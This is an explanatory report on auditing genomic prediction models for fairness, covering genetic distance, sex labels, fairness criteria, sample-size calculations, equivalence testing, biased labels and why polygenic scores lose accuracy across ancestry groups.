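d = √ Σ (xₖ − cₖ)²

Here xₖ is the person's position on axis k and cₖ is the average position of the discovery sample. Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, used 20 axes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, used 40 and weighted each squared difference in proportion to the genetic variation along that axis. They divided the result by the average distance within the discovery sample, so that a typical member of that sample has a distance of 1. With White British participants as the discovery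 sample, Han Chinese people from Beijing had an average distance of about 102, and Yoruba people from Ibadan about 193.

Distances calculated with different formulas are not comparable. For example, on two axes with the centre at (0, 0), people at (3, 4) and (4, −3) both have an unweighted distance of 5. If the first axis has nine times as much variation as the second, weighting the axes by their variation gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the distances become 3.1 and 3.9.

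The main advantage of distance is that it includes everyone. Ding and colleagues could not assign 6% of the people in ATLAS, a Los Angeles biobank, to an ancestry group, but they could calculate a distance for all of them. Distance also shows variation within groups and overlap between them, which matters because polygenic scores generally become less accurate as distance increases.

However, distance does not measure direction. The two people in the example are equally far from the centre by the unweighted formula, but they are about 7.1 apart, so they resemble each other less than either resembles the discovery sample. A test that groups people by distance would put them together, even if the model worked for one and failed for the other.

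Measuring accuracy by distance can hide a model's errors in small groups. Researchers usually have to put people into bins to do this, and Wang and colleagues used bins of 278 people. Suppose a model is wrong 40% of the time for 28 people in a bin, all from one small population, and 10% of the time for the other 250. The error rate for the whole bin is 13%, so the small population's much higher rate would be easy to miss. People at unusual distances can also be left out of the results. Ding and colleagues, for example, did not plot bins with fewer than 50 people.

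Measuring distance also requires a discovery sample with a centre. The training data of a protein language model that learned from many species has no such centre, so a tester would have to measure distance from something else, such as the people in a frequency database.

A tester can report results by both ancestry group and distance. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* did this with data from All of Us, a large US research programme. It compared ancestry groups, then repeated the analysis in 20 equal-sized bins of distance because the thresholds for assigning people to groups are "somewhat subjective".

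### Recorded sex, chromosomal sex and gender

Sex labels can also mean several things. Chromosomal sex is the set of X and Y chromosomes a person has, usually XX or XY. Recorded sex is the entry in a questionnaire or medical record, which may reflect a birth certificate, the person's own answer or a clerk's assumption. Gender is a person's identity and social role as a man, a woman or something else.

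Testing whether a model handles X-chromosome variants correctly requires chromosomal sex, because it determines how many copies of a variant a person can carry. If a hospital's software will take sex from the medical record, the test should use recorded sex too. Gender is more relevant if the suspected cause of a gap is social, such as doctors diagnosing a disease later in women. Davis, Danielsen and Hsiao (2026) reviewed 602 clinical tools in *The Extent Of Gender/Sex Variables Included In Clinical Algorithms Across Medical Specialties* and noted that algorithms with a sex or gender input typically do not specify which aspect of either is supposed to matter.

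Some people have other combinations of sex chromosomes, such as XXY or a single X, and researchers routinely exclude them. Wang and colleagues removed 651 UK Biobank participants, about one in 770, for this reason. Pan-UK Biobank's *Quality Control (QC)* describes the same exclusion. The XX and XY counts in gnomAD add up to everyone in the database, so it has no separate category for these people.

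The Broad Institute protocol also removes anyone whose reported sex does not match their chromosomes. This is a sensible check for swapped samples, since a man's DNA under a woman's record would corrupt the data. But it also excludes transgender people whose recorded sex differs from their chromosomal sex, and some people with intersex conditions. A test on the remaining data can't show how well the model works for any of them. A tester should at least report how many people each filter removed. If the tester can rule out a sample swap another way, such as with an earlier DNA reading from the same person, they can run the model on the excluded people separately.

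Some researchers criticize dividing results by sex. In *Sex in the medical machine*, Ichikawa, Boulicault and colleagues (2025) use Alzheimer's disease to examine how precision-medicine algorithms can entrench bioessentialism, the belief that differences between men and women come from fixed biology. If the women in a dataset had less schooling than the men, and schooling affects dementia test scores, separate models for each sex would learn the effect of schooling as a sex difference. Developers might then apply that supposed difference to women with university degrees.

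This is a strong objection to treating two sex categories as an explanation. It is a weaker objection to using them to check a model for errors, because without separate results nobody would know that the model works worse for women. After finding a gap, the tester should look at schooling, hormones, medication and other possible causes before attributing it to sex.

### Intersecting strata

Reporting results separately by ancestry and by sex can still hide a failure. For example, suppose a model is tested on four groups of equal size, and it is wrong for 10% of European women and African men but 20% of European men and African women. The error rate is then 15% for women, men, Europeans and Africans. The difference appears only when results are broken down by ancestry and sex together.

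Six ancestry groups, two sexes and three age bands combine to make 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 cells. The table is based on the group sizes in Pan-UK Biobank's *Technical overview* and on the generous assumptions that each group divides evenly among its six cells and that 2% of people in every cell have the disease.

| Ancestry group | People | People per cell | Cases per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 420,531 | 70,089 | 1,402 |
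| Central/South Asian | 8,876 | 1,479 | 30 |
| African | 6,636 | 1,106 | 22 |
| East Asian | 2,709 | 452 | 9 |
| Middle Eastern | 1,599 | 267 | 5 |
| Admixed American | 980 | 163 | 3 |

The 30 non-European cells contain less than 5% of the people, and 18 of them have fewer than ten cases each. Real cells would be more uneven, and some of the youngest might have no cases of a disease of old age. Even without splitting by sex and age, groups often have too few cases. Karczewski and colleagues analyzed a disease in a non-European group only if it had at least 50 cases there, and could analyze only 922 of their 7,266 traits in all six groups.

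A tester can merge age bands, or use a statistical model that estimates results for small cells partly from data on similar ones. Both methods assume that the combined cells behave alike, which may be what the tester needs to check. It is therefore best to choose a few important combinations before seeing any results, and to list the cells that are too small to judge. The number of people needed in each cell depends on the measure and on the size of the gap the tester wants to detect.

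### Whether to keep ancestry categories

Some researchers want to stop using ancestry categories. The National Academies conclude that ancestry labels are often scientifically unnecessary, and that readers easily confuse continental groups with races. *Genomic supremacy* criticizes a study that others had cited as evidence that self-described race matches genetic ancestry. People in the study's "African descent" category had from 10.6% to 100% African ancestry. *What it means to abandon race in science?* (Yudell and Hammonds, 2024) discusses criticism of a figure in *Nature* that confused race with ancestry by using racial categories to present the genetic diversity of All of Us participants. According to Cromer and colleagues, expert guidance now favours continuous measures of genetic similarity over ancestry categories.

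Continuous measures still require judgement. *What is ancestry?* points out that measures of similarity also depend on which reference populations researchers choose and how they label them. Removing categories can also hide harm. Tallman found the excess of suspect variants in East Africans because he had given them their own group. Measuring distance from the European centre instead might have mixed them with other people. His result supports using finer groups rather than continental ones.

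There is also a case for keeping race and ethnicity in some tests. *Implications of self-identified race, ethnicity, and genetic ancestry on genetic association studies* (Johnson and Pasaniuc, 2024) argues that ignoring race and ethnicity altogether is too simplistic, because they have shaped healthcare in the United States and can carry information about people's living conditions. A hospital that wants to know whether its Black patients receive worse predictions has to compare results by race, whatever the cause of any difference. The National Academies' advice does not rule this out, since the use of race in clinical care was outside the committee's remit.

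On balance, the case against ancestry categories is strongest when researchers use them to explain a difference or to stand in for a person's genome. For detecting errors, it is better to use both categories and genetic distance, with groups as fine as the data allow. The tester should publish the reference panel, the cut-off for assigning people to groups and the number left unassigned, so that others can check whether a gap persists when the group boundaries change.

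## Choosing fairness measures and sample sizes

Once the groups are fixed, a tester has to decide which measure to compare between them and how many people each group needs. The choice of measure depends on whether the model predicts a quantity such as height, ranks people or variants by risk, or sorts them into "high risk" and "low risk".

### Measures of performance

For a quantity, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the trait that the predictions account for:

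R² = 1 − Σ(observed − predicted)² / Σ(observed − mean)²

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that predicts the average for everyone has an R² of 0. R² also depends on how much the trait varies in the group. Suppose a polygenic score accounts for 10 units of variance in each of two groups, while everything else contributes 90 units in one and 190 in the other. R² is 0.10 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, although the score explains the same amount of variance in both. A lower R² in one group therefore does not prove that the genetic part of a model works less well there.

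For a disease, the AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score of case > score of non-case) + ½ P(scores are equal)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, doubling everyone's predicted risk leaves it unchanged.

When a model flags people who score above a cut-off, a tester can count its errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and the model flags 120, of whom 60 have the disease.

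| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | flagged cases ÷ all cases | 60/100 = 60% |
| Precision | flagged cases ÷ everyone flagged | 60/120 = 50% |
| False-positive rate | flagged non-cases ÷ all non-cases | 60/900 = 6.7% |
| Selection rate | everyone flagged ÷ everyone | 120/1,000 = 12% |

The same formulas work for a variant effect predictor, with harmful variants as the cases and harmless ones as the non-cases.

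Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed rate of disease. Of the people with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should fall ill. The simplest check divides the observed number of cases by the expected number, which should give about 1. A finer check sorts people into bins by predicted risk and averages the errors, which gives the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ (share of people in the bin) × |observed rate − mean predicted risk|

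*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, also reports the largest error in any bin, because an average can hide large errors in one range of risks.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is misleading when groups differ in size. It averages the absolute gap between predicted and observed risk across bins, so chance deviations in different bins can't cancel out. If a model correctly predicts a 10% risk for a bin, the observed rate will still differ from 10% by an average of about 5 percentage points with 20 people in the bin, compared with half a point with 2,000. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore look worse in the smaller group.

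### Criteria for comparing groups

A fairness criterion states which of these measures should be equal across groups. Each one can reveal a different harm.

| Criterion | What should be equal | Harm it can reveal in genetic screening |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (statistical parity) | Share of people flagged | A programme offers extra scans to far fewer people in one group |
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | Sensitivity and false-positive rate | The model misses more cases in one group, or sends more healthy people for needless tests |
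| Equal precision (predictive parity) | Share of flagged people who are cases | A "high risk" result means less in one group |
| Equal calibration | Observed disease rate at each predicted risk | A doctor quotes a risk of 20% to people whose real risk is 10% |

Equal selection rates are a poor goal when a disease is more common in one group. A breast cancer model that flagged men and women at the same rate would flag too many men or too few women. But equality of selection rates is the only criterion in the table that a tester can check without knowing who has the disease, so a gap between groups can serve as an early warning.

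*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced equalized odds. It requires a model to flag the same proportion of people with the disease in every group. The same must hold among people who don't have it. The model can still flag more people overall in a group where the disease is more common.

Roy and colleagues choose measures by the consequences of each kind of error. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they give priority to missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because each hour of delay in treatment leads to more deaths. Fixing the alarm rate matters because a model can raise its sensitivity in any group by flagging more people. By the same reasoning, sensitivity should come first if a high polygenic score leads to an earlier mammogram. If it could lead to preventive surgery, precision and the false-positive rate matter more. Calibration is essential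 if a doctor will tell patients their predicted risk.

### Why the criteria conflict

When disease rates differ, a model usually can't satisfy all these criteria. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed this with an equation that links the measures, where p is the disease rate:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × sensitivity

In the example above, the disease rate was 10%, the precision 0.5 and the sensitivity 0.6, so the false-positive rate was 6.7%. Now take a second group of 1,000 people with a disease rate of 20% and the same precision and sensitivity. The model finds 120 of the 200 cases and also flags 120 of the 800 healthy people, a false-positive rate of 15%. To lower this rate to 6.7% without losing sensitivity, a developer would have to improve the model for the second group. Precision in that group would then rise to 69%,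 so the groups would differ in precision instead.

Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The tool's defenders replied that its calibration and precision were similar for both groups. Both findings were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the tool could not have both equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups.

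Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for predicted risks, without any cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for cases in both groups, and the same average score for non-cases in both groups. If a model is calibrated, its average prediction in a group equals the disease rate p. With an average score of y for cases and x for non-cases, this means that

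p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Two groups can share the same x and y only if they have the same disease rate p or the model predicts perfectly, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can approximately meet all three conditions only if one of these two exceptions approximately holds.

A difference in false-positive rates therefore doesn't prove that a model is defective for one group. But it still causes harm, even if the theorems explain the difference. In the example, healthy people in the second group are more than twice as likely to undergo needless tests. The tester should choose the main criterion based on the likely harms before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that the model satisfies.

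### How an overall score hides a gap

Overall sensitivity is the average of the groups' sensitivities, weighted by each group's number of cases. Suppose a test set has 900 European cases, of which the model finds 80%, and 100 African cases, of which it finds 50%. It finds 720 + 50 = 770 of the 1,000 cases, so its overall sensitivity is 77%. If it missed every African case, its overall sensitivity would still be 72%.

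Choosing between models by their overall score can also widen a gap. If a new version finds 84% of the European cases and 30% of the African ones, its overall sensitivity is 78.6%. A developer who looked only at that figure would choose it over the old version.

A model can have an overall AUC well above 0.5 even if it cannot distinguish cases from non-cases within any group. For example, suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 2% of another group of the same size. If a model gives everyone in the first group the same high score and everyone in the second the same low score, its AUC is 0.5 within each group. Its overall AUC is still 0.73, because most of the cases are in the first group. The tester should therefore compute the AUC separately for each group.

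### How many cases each group needs

Sensitivity depends only on people with the disease, so its precision depends on the number of cases and not on the size of the whole group. For a sensitivity s measured in n cases, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

With 20 cases, a sensitivity of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 72%. With 100 cases, the margin is about 10 points, and halving that would take 400 cases. The formula for this margin fails near 0% and 100%. If a model finds all 20 cases, the calculated margin is zero, even though a model with a true sensitivity of 86% would find all 20 about 5% of the time.

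Comparing two groups takes more cases, because both estimates are uncertain. The number needed also depends on power, the probability that the test will detect a gap of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases per group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₂(1 − s₂)] / (s₁ − s₂)²

Distinguishing a sensitivity of 80% from one of 70% requires 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21)/0.01, or about 290 cases per group. If 2% of people have the disease, each group needs about 14,500 people to include that many cases. Distinguishing 80% from 75% requires about 1,090 cases per group.

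None of the non-European groups in Pan-UK Biobank has 14,500 people. A smaller group can be enough if the comparison group is very large, because the model's sensitivity in the large group is almost exactly known. With the biobank's 420,531 Europeans as the comparison group, the smaller group would need only about 170 cases, or 8,400 people at a prevalence of 2%. The Central/South Asian group of 8,876 would be just large enough, but the African group of 6,636 would not.

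A tester can also recruit patients directly instead of waiting for cases to appear in a biobank. This sample can be used to measure sensitivity if the patients are typical of people with the disease. It can't be used to measure precision or calibration directly, because the disease is far more common in a sample that is half patients than in the population. The tester then has to calculate precision from sensitivity, the false-positive rate and an outside estimate of the disease rate.

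Other measures have their own requirements. For R², the approximate margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × 2 × √R² × (1 − R²)/√n

where n is the number of people. An R² of 0.10 has a margin of about 0.02 in 2,709 people, the size of Pan-UK Biobank's East Asian group, and of nearly 0.04 in its 980 admixed Americans. For an AUC of 0.70, a standard approximation gives a margin of about 0.13 with 20 cases and 0.06 with 100, assuming many more non-cases.

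Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe two rules of thumb: at least 100 cases and 100 non-cases for the AUC, and at least 200 of each for a calibration curve. They prefer calculations tailored to the model, because the required sample size also depends on the spread of its predictions. To show how unreliable small tests are, they simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated COVID-19 model, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the apparent risk ranged from 0% to about 30%.

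Small groups can also make a model look unusually good. Ponikowska, Di Domenico and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Medicine in Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, tested a cholesterol score from the company Allelica in the All of Us cohort. They measured how much the odds of very high LDL cholesterol rose with each standard deviation of the score. The odds ratio was 4.5 (95% interval 1.6 to 12.8) in people of South Asian ancestry, who made up only about 1% of the cohort, and 1.9 (1.6 to 2.3) in people of African ancestry. The South Asian interval contains the whole African interval, so the higher odds ratio does not establish that the score worked better for South Asians.

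Testing many groups and measures requires even more cases. If a tester makes 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no real gaps exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 84%. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to at most 5% by dividing the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 36 comparisons, telling 80% from 70% would then take about 600 cases per group instead of 290. Choosing a few main comparisons in advance avoids much of this increase.

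### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% in one group and 70% in another, so it misses cases 50% more often in the second group. With only 20 cases per group, a test has about an 11% chance of detecting this gap, so the result will usually be "no significant difference."

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a similar result from a simulation with a known gap of 15 percentage points. The test detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had five people and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling a subgroup "unresolved" if the test finds no significant gap, and publishing its size, confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. Roy and colleagues point out that a clean audit result looks the same whether no disparity exists, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group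 was too small.

Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated the minimum group sizes for selection rates. If a screening programme selects 10% of the population for extra scans, a group with no members selected must have at least 35 people for its disadvantage to be significant. Their method adapts the test to the size of the group, which prevents false findings of disparity based on a handful of people. However, it still starts by assuming no disparity, so a group with little data passes the test by default.

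Equivalence testing reverses this assumption. The tester first sets an equivalence margin, the largest acceptable gap, and then assumes that the real gap is at least that large. The model passes only if the data rule this out. As *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains, equivalence testing also solves the opposite problem in very large datasets, where an ordinary test flags gaps too small to matter.

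The usual method is called two one-sided tests. One test asks whether the data rule out a gap beyond the lower limit, and the other does the same for the upper limit. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the margin. These are possible results for a difference in sensitivity, with a margin of 10 percentage points either way:

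| 90% confidence interval for the gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −3 to +6 points | Any gap is within the margin |
| +2 to +8 points | A gap exists, but it is within the margin |
| +12 to +25 points | The gap exceeds the margin |
| −11 to +31 points | Unresolved |

The last interval is typical of a comparison with 20 cases per group. If the true sensitivity is 80% in both groups, showing equivalence within 10 percentage points with 80% power takes about 275 cases per group. A margin of 5 points raises this to about 1,100.

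The strictness of an equivalence test depends on its margin. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* uses relative risks between 0.80 and 1.25, while *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction* allows a difference of 2 percentage points in accuracy between self-reported racial groups. A 10-point margin for sensitivity would allow up to 10 extra missed cases per 100. Doctors and patients can judge whether that is tolerable, but should do so before anyone sees the results.

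When a result is unresolved, someone must still decide what to do. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops separate tests for certifying that a gap exceeds the tolerance and for screening, where the priority is to avoid missing such a gap. A regulator who wants to penalize a company needs certification. A hospital deciding whether to investigate further would do better with screening, though it would have to accept more false alarms.

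### Biased and missing labels

All these calculations assume that the tester knows who has the disease or which variants are harmful. In health records, a missing diagnosis can mean that the patient is healthy or that no doctor has recognized the disease. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* attributes lower rates of recorded diagnoses in underrepresented groups to systemic racism, bias among practitioners and poor access to care.

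Missing diagnoses can make a model appear to perform differently in two groups when it performs equally well in both. Suppose each group has 2,000 people, 200 of whom have the disease. In each, the model flags 240 people, including 120 with the disease, so its sensitivity is 60% and its precision is 50%. In one group, doctors have diagnosed only half of the cases, chosen at random. Only 60 of the people flagged in that group have a recorded diagnosis, so the model's precision appears to be 25%, and its false-positive rate appears to be 9.5% instead of 6.7%. Measured sensitivity is still 60%, since the model finds 60 of the 100 recorded cases, but only because the missing diagnoses are random. If doctors mostly diagnose people with a strong family history, whose polygenic scores also tend to be high, sensitivity will be overestimated.

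More data of the same kind would not correct these errors. One solution is to combine the biased labels with a large unlabeled sample that represents the population better. *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, 2025) develops such a method and applies it to MutPred2, a variant effect predictor, using labeled variants from ClinVar and unlabeled variants, with frequencies for each ancestry group, from gnomAD.

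The method assumes that harmful variants fall into several overlapping types, each forming a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster in the features that the predictor uses. Harmless variants have their own types. The types must be the same in ClinVar, in gnomAD and in every ancestry group, and only their proportions may differ. An algorithm estimates these proportions, then gives each ClinVar variant a weight for each group:

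weight = how common such variants are among the group's harmful variants / how common they are among ClinVar's harmful variants

The group's estimated sensitivity is this weight averaged over ClinVar's harmful variants, counting zero for any variant the predictor does not flag. The estimated false-positive rate is the same average over the harmless variants. Suppose a predictor finds 50% of one type of harmful variant and 90% of the rest. If the difficult type makes up 20% of ClinVar's harmful variants, sensitivity in ClinVar is 82%. If it makes up 40% in an underrepresented group, the true sensitivity there is 74%. The weighted average gives 74% without using any ancestry labels from ClinVar.

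In simulations with the strongest selection bias, the ordinary estimates of fairness gaps were wrong by 25 to 40 percentage points in some settings. The errors of the corrected estimates grew only slightly as the bias increased. A version of the method that used only each group's own labels performed worse when the smaller group had 125 labeled examples. However, the simulations favoured the method because the researchers generated the data from the kind of clusters it assumes and supplied the number of clusters.

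De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues compared MutPred2's performance for non-Finnish Europeans with its performance for four other groups, using three measures and three cut-offs. All 36 gaps were below 2.1 percentage points, although 15 were statistically significant. Sensitivity differed most between Europeans (56.6%) and the African/African American group (55.5%). The researchers concluded that there was minimal evidence of unfairness, which is reasonable because a gap of one point, even if statistically significant, would fall well within most equivalence margins.

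This conclusion depends on assumptions that cannot be fully checked with the data. If an underrepresented group has a type of harmful variant that is missing from ClinVar, no weighting can show how the predictor performs on it. The method also assumes the labels are correct, so it cannot detect harmless variants that laboratories have wrongly called harmful. The analysis covered only variants that appear in a single ancestry group in gnomAD, which made up 58% of the variants with frequency data. Which variants appear in only one group depends partly on how many people from each group were sampled, and differences in allele frequency can create or hide a gap.

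The method also needs the features behind each prediction, which developers often don't release. *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification* (Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers can apply it to only two of the seven predictors that experts recommend for clinical use.

When labels are scarce, *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) offers a method that estimates the missing outcomes from a small labeled sample and uses those estimates to make the fairness measures more precise. This could help a hospital that can pay experts to review a few hundred records. The hospital should choose those records at random within each group, so that the labeled patients represent the rest.

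### Simulated and pooled data

Simulated data cannot show how well a model performs in a real group, because the simulation's designer decides how disease arises in that group. The designer can copy allele frequencies and linkage disequilibrium from real genomes, but has to choose the genetic effects, the disease rate and the influence of the environment. If the designer makes these the same in every group, the simulation cannot reveal a performance gap caused by real differences in them.

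In *FFT-GA-BC*, Nasir, Rehmat and colleagues (2026) used 950 synthetic records from six ancestry groups to test a system for analysing genetic data across hospitals. The proportions of harmful and harmless variants were nearly the same in every group, and no feature carried more than 2% of the information needed to predict the classification. In about 6% of the records, the original and changed DNA letters were identical, which is impossible for a real variant of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that the data contain almost no signal and that the system still needs validation on real patients. Similar results across these six groups would therefore not be evidence that the system performs equally well across real ancestry groups.

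Simulation is better suited to testing the audit itself, because the designer knows which gaps are real. Roy and colleagues built artificial patient data with known causes of disparity and checked whether their tool could identify those causes. It was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong features to examine, it missed all 48 disparities that came from the model and gave no warning. Before collecting data, a tester can also simulate a gap in a group of the planned size to see how often the test would find it.

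Pooling East Asian participants from several biobanks can provide enough cases for a test. The tester should first compare the results from each biobank, because differences in age, recruitment or the definition of the disease can be mistaken for differences in the model's performance. Pooling different ancestry groups is riskier. Ponikowska and colleagues put 497 people of Middle Eastern descent into a category with admixed and unclassified participants, where they made up less than 2% of the total. A result for that category gives almost no information about how well the score works in Middle Eastern people.

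Statistical models can partially pool groups, which pulls uncertain estimates toward the average. Suppose sensitivity averages 80% across groups and typically varies by about 5 percentage points between them. If a genomic model finds 10 of 20 cases in a small group, partial pooling changes the estimated sensitivity from 50% to about 75%. Five sixths of the weight comes from the other groups, which could hide a real failure in the small one. With 100 cases and the same observed sensitivity, the estimate would be 65%, because the group's own data would get half the weight.

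A tester who uses partial pooling should therefore also publish the group's own case count and confidence interval. If the result is still unclear, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the model reaches its decisions and which features it uses. For a polygenic score, the tester could check how many of its variants occur in the group and whether those variants are likely causes of the disease or only markers.

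## Why polygenic scores lose accuracy across ancestries

A polygenic score trained on people of European ancestry usually predicts less accurately in other groups, and least accurately in people of African ancestry. Geneticists attribute the loss to differences in linkage disequilibrium (LD), allele frequencies, effect sizes, environment and measurement, and to variants missed in the discovery sample. The mix of causes varies by trait, so the accuracy gap for one trait is a poor guide to the gap for another.

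### Early findings

*Human Demographic History Impacts Genetic Risk Prediction across Diverse Populations* (Martin, Gignoux and colleagues, 2017) used published association studies to calculate scores for eight traits in populations around the world. Predicted height fell with genetic distance from Europeans, although West Africans are about as tall as Europeans on average. The study then simulated 200,000 Europeans, 200,000 East Asians and 200,000 Africans in whom the same variants had the same effects on disease, and ran a GWAS on the Europeans only. The resulting scores usually matched true risk best in Europeans. In the other groups, the average score was too high or too low, and the direction of the error was unpredictable.

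A population's average score depends on its allele frequencies because each marker contributes 2pβ to that average, where p is the allele frequency and β is the marker's weight in the score. If β is 0.2 and p falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the contribution drops from 0.12 to 0.02. Variants outside the score may have shifted the population's true risk the other way, so a low average score is not evidence of low average risk. This problem is separate from poor accuracy within a group, where the score fails to distinguish one member from another.

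*Current clinical use of polygenic scores will risk exacerbating health disparities* (Martin, Kanai and colleagues, 2019) measured accuracy within groups for 17 body measurements and blood traits in UK Biobank. In the author manuscript, accuracy in Europeans was 1.6 times that in Hispanic/Latino Americans, 1.7 times that in South Asians, 2.5 times that in East Asians and 4.9 times that in Africans. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work for losses of 37% in South Asians, 50% in East Asians and 78% in Africans, which correspond to ratios of 1.6, 2.0 and 4.5. The order of the groups is the same in both sets of figures. *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* (2026) reports a loss of about 80% in African-ancestry cohorts, both in the 2019 analysis and in a later one of 245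 traits.

Martin, Kanai and colleagues also ran GWAS of equal size in British and Japanese people. Each set of scores predicted better in the population it was trained on, so Europeans are not simply easier to predict. Neither set worked well in British people of African descent.

Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, found that accuracy varied with age, sex and socioeconomic status even among people of the same ancestry. Differences in LD or allele frequency are unlikely to explain this, because both are similar across people in one ancestry group.

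Ding and colleagues then replaced ancestry groups with genetic distance and found an average correlation of −0.95 between distance and accuracy across 84 traits. In ATLAS, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth of European-ancestry patients than in the nearest tenth, and about the same as in the nearest tenth of Hispanic/Latino patients. However, "accuracy" here is a calculation of how closely a score should track a person's genetic predisposition, given the uncertainty in the estimated effects. The calculation assumes that each variant has the same effect in everyone, and Ding and colleagues call the result an upper bound on real accuracy.

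### Linkage disequilibrium

A marker predicts less accurately in a population where its link to the causal variant is weaker. The loss may be small for one marker, but a score adds up thousands of markers. Researchers can rarely use the causal variants instead because, as Martin, Kanai and colleagues explain, most of a score's predictive power comes from effects too small to trace to a single variant.

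LD differs less between populations in regions of low recombination, where paired chromosomes rarely swap segments. If LD differences reduce accuracy, markers in these regions should transfer better. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026), Saunders, Vrieze and Liu tested this with European-trained scores for five smoking and drinking traits in 217,812 All of Us participants. They divided the markers into quarters by recombination rate and calculated relative accuracy, which is R² in a group divided by R² in Europeans. Relative accuracy was 34% lower in the highest-recombination quarter than in the lowest for the admixed American group, 30% lower for the African group and 72% lower for the East Asian group.

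This supports a role for LD, but most of the gap remained in the lowest quarter. Relative accuracy in that quarter was 32% in the admixed American group, 2.7% in the African group and 26% in the East Asian group, close to the complete scores' 36%, 3.8% and 22.5%.

### Allele frequency

A marker also contributes less to a score's variance, 2p(1 − p)β², where fewer people differ at it. If β stays the same and p falls from 0.30 to 0.05, the contribution changes as follows:

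at p = 0.30: 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 × β² = 0.42β²

at p = 0.05: 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × β² = 0.095β²

The marker now contributes about 77% less variance, although each copy of the allele has the same effect as before. Suppose the same happened to every marker in a score that accounts for 10 of 100 units of variance in the discovery population. The score would account for 2.3 units in the second population. If everything else still contributed 90 units, R² would fall from 10% to about 2.5%.

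Frequencies can rise as well as fall, and a change from 0.05 to 0.30 more than quadruples a marker's contribution. But the rises and falls don't cancel out, because the power of a GWAS to detect a variant depends on the same quantity, 2p(1 − p)β². A European GWAS is therefore most likely to find variants that happen to be common in Europeans. Martin, Kanai and colleagues confirmed that variants in the GWAS Catalog are on average more common in European populations than in East Asian or African ones. In UK Biobank, Wang, Lin and colleagues found that at the markers in their height score, the expected share of people with two different alleles, 2p(1 − p), fell as genetic distance increased. They consider this a major reason for the score's declining accuracy.

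### Variants missing from the discovery sample

Sometimes the discovery sample lacks an important variant. *The effect of long-range linkage disequilibrium on allele-frequency dynamics under stabilizing selection* (2026) describes how a variant from an ancestral population can survive in one descendant population and disappear from another. A GWAS in the population that lost the variant cannot estimate its effect, however many people take part.

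The Duffy-null variant is strongly associated with counts of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, in people of African ancestry. It is rare among White British participants in UK Biobank, so Ding and colleagues' training data excluded it. When they applied their neutrophil score in ATLAS, the score rose slightly with genetic distance while actual neutrophil counts fell slightly. They attribute the mismatch partly to the missing variant.

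Another example is rs671, a variant in the gene *ALDH2* that strongly affects how the body processes alcohol. It is common in East Asian populations and extremely rare elsewhere. Saunders and colleagues found that a score for weekly drinks trained on 160,775 people of East Asian ancestry worked far better in East Asians than any other score, mainly because of this variant, even though the European discovery sample was 15 times as large.

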